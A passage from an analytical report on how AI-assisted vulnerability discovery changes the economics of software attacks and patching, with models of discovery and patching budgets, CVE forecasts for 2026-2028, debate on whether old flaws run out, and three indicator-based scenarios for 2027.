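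Cosandal and colleagues also calculate how to divide a fixed budget between discovery and patching. The defender should first give patching enough capacity to keep up with new flaws, then split the rest equally between the two. If the total budget is 0.7 and new flaws appear at a rate of 0.3, patching first gets 0.3 and the remaining 0.4 is split equally, so the best division is 0.2 for discovery and 0.5 for patching.

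The equal split assumes that a given increase in speed costs the same for both tasks. AI has made discovery much cheaper, which is a reason to move money to patching. If discovery costs a quarter as much as patching and the goal is to minimize a flaw's average lifetime, the best plan spends twice as much on spare patching capacity as on discovery.

In the paper's AI example, each flaw suffers an average of 34 attacks before it is patched. AI then doubles the rates at which attackers arrive and attract others, and also doubles the defender's discovery and patching rates. The expected number of attacks becomes infinite, even though both sides improve by the same factor. The last two rows of the table apply the paper's formula to other assumptions.

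| Rates that double | Net attacker growth | Discovery | Spare patching capacity | Expected attacks per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| Attacker arrival and attraction, discovery, patching | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | Infinite |
| The same, plus the speed at which each attacker finishes and leaves | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
| All of these, plus the appearance of new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

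The alarming result depends on more attackers arriving while their finishing speed stays constant. If AI also doubles that speed, attacks fall well below the original 34. If every rate doubles, the same events happen in half the time, so the number stays at 34. The example shows that equal improvement can leave defenders worse off, depending on which rates AI changes.

No data on real attacks support the model, and the simulations only confirm that the formulas are correct. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the team has patched it, so it leaves out the months users may take to install the fix.

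*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) lets attackers respond to the defence instead of arriving automatically. The defender invests first, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. Searching stops paying once

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ value of an attack × search productivity ÷ search cost.

If AI doubles an attacker's productivity and halves the cost, productivity per unit of cost quadruples. A defender who doubles both discovery and repair keeps up, because their combined effect also quadruples, but doubling discovery alone isn't enough. Better discovery by the defender can even make attackers search harder at first, while they still have a chance of finding the flaw before the defender does.

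### One component, many victims

Open-source components give both attackers and defenders economies of scale, because one exploit for a widely used library may work against thousands of organizations and one upstream fix can protect them all. Most of the advantage comes from a few popular components, as the Maven data showed.

Suppose 5,000 organizations use a component, and an exploit and a fix for it each cost $10,000, or $2 per organization. If each organization also spends $200 on testing and installing the fix, that adds $1 million. Even if AI made the fix free, the defenders' total bill would fall by only about 1%. Attackers also pay something for each victim, but an AI agent that carries out the attack can reduce that cost.

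The theft of data from Equifax, an American credit agency, shows how a single unpatched installation can expose an organization. In March 2017, Apache announced a critical flaw in Struts, its open-source web framework. Murphy and Stone describe how Equifax began patching at once and finished within days, but overlooked one old web application. Apache's fix worked, but attackers got in through the unpatched application in May and took records on about 148 million people.

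Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, caused the same kind of delay as Log4j. Operators could update web servers quickly, but owners of firewalls and industrial control systems that contained the library waited weeks for an update, or never got one if the maker had gone out of business.

Attackers used to have little reason to target a component with few users, which may also have nobody available to write a fix. If exploits become cheap enough, attackers can profit by targeting many such components. Defenders don't get the same benefit, because each fix still needs a maintainer's attention and protects only a few organizations.

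Pesoli and colleagues therefore want companies to pay for finding and checking flaws in the components they depend on, and to send maintainers a tested patch with each report. They would judge these programmes by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Such programmes would help most where a maintainer is active, but each user would still have to install the fix.

### Observations that would distinguish the models

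The models make different predictions about who suffers attacks, how attackers get in and what they do afterwards.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of exploits kept most flaws unused (Allodi and colleagues) | Attackers use more flaws per software version and replace exploits sooner | Attackers reuse exploits for as long as before, although new ones are cheap |
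| Low profits protected slow organizations (Murphy and Stone) | Attacks spread to smaller victims, with less income from each | The mix of victims stays the same as attacks become cheaper |
| Attackers switch to the cheapest way in (Pesoli and colleagues) | Break-ins through flaws replace those with stolen passwords | Break-ins through flaws rise and the others don't fall |
| Human work after entry limits the harm (experts in Murray and colleagues' study) | Break-ins rise faster than thefts and ransom payments | All of them rise at the same rate |
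| Attackers attract more attackers (Cosandal and colleagues) | More and more groups attack a flaw the longer it stays unpatched | Interest in a flaw fades even while many systems remain open |

The available data are only a weak test of these claims. Attackers' limited capacity could explain why the number of exploited flaws has grown slowly and has stayed constant at the Glasswing firms, but these counts don't measure how many victims attackers reach with each flaw.

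The PaperCut attacker took full control of only a few victims' networks. This is consistent with a limit on how much work the attacker could do after breaking in, but the AI agents may also have tried and failed to take over the other networks. To distinguish these explanations, investigators would have to record failed attempts as well as break-ins, and count victims by size and by how the attacker got in. They would also need to use the same sensors and definitions each year, because better detection at small organizations would look like attackers targeting them more often.

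## Forecasts of flaws, attacks and fixes for the next few years

In February 2026, the security association FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 CVE records for the year. KIberblick reports that VulnCheck's count passed 100,000 on 13 November. Any forecast for 2027 and beyond now depends on whether searching old software for flaws eventually uses them up, which researchers have disputed for twenty years.

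### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

FIRST considered a much higher total possible. Its 90% range was 30,012 to 117,673 records, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast*. DRJ reports that FIRST made the range lopsided to allow for unexpectedly high totals. The method performed well for 2025, with an error of 7.48%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026*.

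*CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) raised the forecast in May. Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team, used exponential smoothing, which averages past daily counts, giving recent days the most weight, and extends the pattern into the future.

| Forecast or count | Date in 2026 | CVE records for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FIRST, median | February | 59,427 |
| Gamblin | 5 May | 65,632 |
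| Experts, according to Greig | 30 September | 96,000 |
| Already published, according to Lbath and colleagues | 31 October | 89,749 |
| Year's total if November and December match October | | About 124,000 |

The last figure is above FIRST's 90% range. An average of about 14,000 records a month over the last two months would be enough to exceed it.

FIRST's forecast still looked reasonable in spring. *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs* (Salivio, 2026) gives the February median as 59,427 and reports that disclosures were running 46.3% above the earlier projection. But the 46.3% comes from Gamblin's monthly figures, which add up to only 43,757 for the year. If the published median is divided among the months in the same proportions, the excess through April was only about 8%. Most of the error came from May to October, when organizations published about 69,500 records,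 twice the 33,600 that Gamblin's revised model had predicted.

Smoothing can't account for a cause that has barely begun to affect the data. Gamblin wrote in May that AI-assisted auditing would become important in the second half of the year, but the model used only past counts. At the time, Gamblin attributed the growth mainly to bookkeeping. GitHub had published 4,313 records from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was adding CVE identifiers to old advisories.

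FIRST's median forecasts are 51,018 records for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028. The monthly count would have to fall by three quarters from its October level for 2027 to end at 51,018. A full year at October's rate would bring about 203,000 records, more than FIRST's upper limit of nearly 193,000 for 2028.

Lbath and colleagues built a scenario in which the surge peaks and then fades. They started from the number of records that credit an AI system, which grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026 (plausible range 5.3 to 14.8). They assumed that this growth slows until the number peaks at the time three practitioners expect the surge to end, and that the number then halves every 10 to 24 months.

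The growth rate is also less certain than its range implies. In every quarter of 2026, records naming an AI system made up 2.4 to 2.8% of all records, so they grew about as fast as the total that year. Most of their growth beyond that came from a jump around the turn of the year.

If the total peaked at 17,000 records a month and then fell at these rates, it would still take between 20 months and four years to return to its January 2026 level of about 4,300.

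### Will AI run out of old flaws?

Dontje and Yves Younan, also of Talos, expect the surge to level off because there is only so much old code to search. In Hinton's summary of their argument, AI models are finding known types of flaw in decades of old code more efficiently, but they have not found a new type. Developers can also have AI check new code before release. Dontje and Younan compare the surge to the history of format string flaws, which come from a mistake in how a program handles text templates. These flaws emerged as a new type in 2000, and discoveries rose until 2005 and then declined.

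The comparison is a better guide to the shape of the curve than to its timing. Format string flaws come from one recognizable mistake that simple tools can search for, while AI systems find many types of flaw, including some that depend on what the program is supposed to do. Even format string discoveries took five years to peak, which would be 2031 if counted from the release of Mythos Preview.

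These forecasts rest on different assumptions about how many flaws exist. In 2014 the security writer Bruce Schneier distinguished between sparse and plentiful vulnerabilities. Fixing 40 flaws makes a program much safer if it contains 50, but leaves an attacker with almost as much choice as before if it contains 5,000. Talos's argument holds only if flaws are sparse enough for AI systems to find most of them.

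Older research found evidence for both views. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Rescorla, who found no clear depletion of vulnerabilities in mature software, and a 2006 study by Ozment and Schechter, who found that vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD declined after years of audits. OpenBSD's developers give security unusual priority, so the decline may show what sustained effort can achieve rather than what usually happens.

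In late 2026, severe flaws at least ten years old came to light 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Lbath and colleagues see no sign of exhaustion in the code they could date. However, finds can keep rising while the stock shrinks, if people search harder. Take 10,000 flaws and a search that finds 10% of the remaining ones for each unit of effort, with effort doubling every round:

| Round | Effort | Flaws at the start | Found | Found per unit of effort |
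|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 900 |
| 3 | 4 | 7,200 | 2,880 | 720 |

The number of flaws found almost triples, although only 4,320 remain after the third round. Only the last column shows the depletion, and nobody can calculate it from CVE records because they don't include how much searching took place. The 2026 records are therefore compatible with Talos's forecast but don't support it.

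Better models make the measurement even harder. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox as an older Claude model had found two Firefox versions earlier. When one model stops finding flaws in a program, a better model may still find many more.

The answer may also differ between programs. By November, curl's maintainers had confirmed only low-severity vulnerabilities among Anthropic's reports. Serious flaws may already be sparse in curl but still plentiful in Firefox.

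Cheaper searching also increases the number of flaws worth finding. Lbath and colleagues project that the cost of a validated finding will eventually fall by a factor of 4.7 a year, a rate they take from Epoch AI's research on AI prices. At that rate, a flaw that costs $10,000 to find would cost about $450 two years later. Searchers who run out of flaws worth finding at today's prices could therefore still have many left once prices fall.

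### New code and new flaws

Old code runs out of flaws only if developers stop adding new ones. Lbath and colleagues cite posts by the security engineer Alex Gaynor and curl's Daniel Stenberg as arguing that fixing bugs one at a time does not converge.

AI increases the amount of new code and can also check it. A team might release 100,000 lines a month with one vulnerability in every 10,000 lines, which adds 10 vulnerabilities. If AI triples the team's output and its checks remove half of the flaws before release, the team adds 15 a month. To keep the number at 10, the flaw rate after checking would have to be two thirds lower than it was without AI. The important figure is the number of vulnerabilities left in released code. Tests of how often a model writes insecure code don't measure this, because reviews and scans catch some of those mistakes.

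Android offers the best evidence that changing how people write new code can reduce flaws. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as developers adopted memory-safe languages, which prevent most such flaws. Of the 15 defences that Lbath and colleagues graded, only memory-safe languages had strong evidence. The Android figures are shares, so they don't measure how much the total number of flaws fell. They also don't measure whether AI-written code has fewer flaws than human-written code in the same language.

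Fixes are new code too, and some of them leave part of the old flaw in place or introduce a new one.

### Does fixing a flaw disarm an attacker?

A fix hinders an attacker only if the attacker has found the same flaw or would have found it. The research organization RAND estimated in 2017 that others rediscover 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. An attacker with 100 secret flaws would lose about six in the first year, and at a constant rate others would take almost 12 years to find half. Meanwhile, defenders could fix thousands of other flaws without affecting this attacker's collection.

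AI could raise the rediscovery rate by enabling more people to search for flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 credited finders from January to October 2026, 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits, up from 51% in 2025. If 2.6 times as many people search and each is equally likely to find a given flaw, a rediscovery rate of 5.7% would rise to about 14%.

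People who use similar models may find the same flaws. Hinton reports that some researchers now publish their findings immediately, arguing that if one AI can find a flaw, any AI can. Such overlap would make long delays before disclosure dangerous, but it would also make defensive scanning more valuable, because defenders would be removing the flaws attackers are about to find.

Known cases of several parties finding the same flaw suggest a higher rediscovery rate than RAND's, but they don't provide a comparable figure. Three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. The PHP flaw drew attention because several parties found it, so it isn't typical. The 18 patches count only rediscoveries that happened before a report, so they don't give a yearly rate. A figure comparable to RAND's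 would require taking a fixed set of secret flaws and counting how many of them other people find within a year.

Researchers could compare two independent searches of the same code to measure how many flaws both found and estimate the total number. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws and another finds 150, with 30 in common. The second team has then found 15% of the first team's flaws. If its 150 flaws are also about 15% of all the flaws in the code, the total is about 1,000. With 100 in common, the estimate would be 300.

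The estimate would be too low if both teams used similar models, because they would miss the same flaws. There could be many vulnerabilities beyond the ones AI systems keep finding. Fixing the ones they find would stop attackers who rely on the same models, but not a skilled team that can find what the models miss.

### What another doubling could mean for attacks

Forecasts of attacks are vaguer than forecasts of disclosures. Greig quotes Kelli Vanderlee of Google Threat Intelligence Group, who expects AI-assisted discovery and exploitation to keep growing in the short to medium term. Her forecast has no number or date, so almost any increase would confirm it. Lojo (2026), in *AI Could Find Flaws Faster Than IT Can Patch in 2027*, predicts that discovery could become faster than patching, though by Verizon's measure organizations were already falling behind on patching in 2025.

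The LessWrong forum contributor tchauvin offers a more hopeful forecast. According to PulseAugur, a site that publishes AI-written summaries, tchauvin expects AI vulnerability discovery to help defenders more than attackers after a riskier transition in 2026 and 2027, when slow patching leaves systems exposed.

Talos's growth figures allow a rough numerical estimate. Records grew by a factor of 2.05 and CISA's additions to its catalogue of exploited flaws by a factor of 1.37. Dividing the logarithms gives

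ln 1.37 / ln 2.05 ≈ 0.44.

If the same relation holds, doubling disclosures again would increase the number of newly listed exploited flaws by about 36% (2^0.44 ≈ 1.36).

Newer data give almost the same ratio. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 CISA additions by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it counts for 2025. The table's second row compares that increase with growth in records through October, so the two periods don't match exactly.

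| Data | Growth in records | Growth in exploited flaws | Ratio | Increase with another doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos, through September | 105% | 37% | 0.44 | 36% |
| Lbath and colleagues for records, KBY Technologies for CISA's additions | 126% | 45% | 0.45 | 37% |
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 against the previous half-year | 45% | 10% | 0.26 | 19% |

The two numbers in the calculation grew over the same period, but neither necessarily caused the other to grow. Hinton notes that more than a third of actively exploited flaws date from 2025 or earlier, so disclosures in 2026 can't explain attacks on them. A few products can also have a large effect on the count. KBY Technologies finds that CISA added 22 flaws in Cisco products, up from 7, which accounts for 15 of the 100 extra flaws.

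The ratio could rise or fall. Disclosures may slow when GitHub finishes adding identifiers to old advisories, which would raise the ratio without any effect on attackers. The ratio would also rise if attackers used AI to exploit flaws they previously ignored. It would fall if AI systems mainly found flaws in obscure code that nobody wants to attack.

Gamblin's analysis fits that last possibility. Gamblin called a flaw actionable if CISA had listed it or its EPSS score was above 10%. The model predicted 10,800 records for GitHub and VulnCheck from May to December, of which only 69 would be actionable. But new flaws have had little time to enter CISA's catalogue, so the true share is probably higher. The prediction also assumes that attackers will keep choosing flaws as they did before.

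### Three scenarios for 2027

**Attacks stay limited by human effort.** In this scenario, AI systems keep finding flaws, but attackers don't have enough people to choose victims, move through their networks and make money from them. The number of new flaws attacked soon after publication would stay almost flat while disclosures continue to grow. Venables (2026) argues in *The Vulnpocalypse* that many vulnerable organizations have so far escaped attack because attackers have limited resources.

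**Attacks on published flaws scale up.** If attackers automate turning patches into exploits and using them, the number of flaws attacked within a month of publication would rise sharply, even if the typical delay before an attack remained a few days. Venables warns that the limits on attackers may not hold as attackers industrialize.

**Defenders clear the stock of old flaws.** In this scenario, software owners find and fix old flaws faster than developers add new ones, and users install the fixes. Attackers then have fewer unknown flaws to use, so the number of zero-days falls. Searches also turn up fewer old flaws.

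VulnCheck's count of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication can help distinguish the first two scenarios. It was about 200 for flaws from the first half of 2026. If the underlying rate stayed the same, later half-year counts would usually fall between 170 and 230. For the third scenario, Google's average of 11 zero-days a month implies 66 in half a year, and at that rate the count would usually fall between about 50 and 82. The thresholds below are rough judgements based on these ranges.

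| Scenario | Indicator | Sign by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Human effort limits attacks | New flaws attacked within 31 days | At most 250 from the first half of 2027, with disclosures up by at least half |
| Attacks on published flaws scale up | New flaws attacked within 31 days | At least 400 from the first half of 2027 |
| Defenders clear the stock | Zero-days, and severe flaws at least ten years old | Fewer than 50 zero-days in half a year, and old severe flaws at half their late-2026 monthly rate |

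A count between 250 and 400 would be inconclusive, and the count would be comparable only if VulnCheck used the same sources as in 2026. The count also would not show whether attackers were using the same few flaws against many more victims. An incident-response firm tracing at least a tenth of its cases to AI agents would be better evidence of that.

A drop in reports of old flaws supports the third scenario only if people keep searching as hard as before. Reports could also fall because bounty programmes stopped paying or maintainers stopped publishing minor flaws. Organizations also have to get better at installing patches. One sign of this would be that the share of known exploited flaws they fully fix returns to its 2024 level of 38%.

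More than one scenario could come true at once. Venables describes some organizations that are patching faster and others that still have many unpatched flaws from earlier years. Browser makers might clear the flaws from much of their old code while attackers use AI against routers and business software that owners rarely update. Worldwide totals could hide both trends, so the indicators would need separate counts for products that update themselves and those that people must patch by hand.
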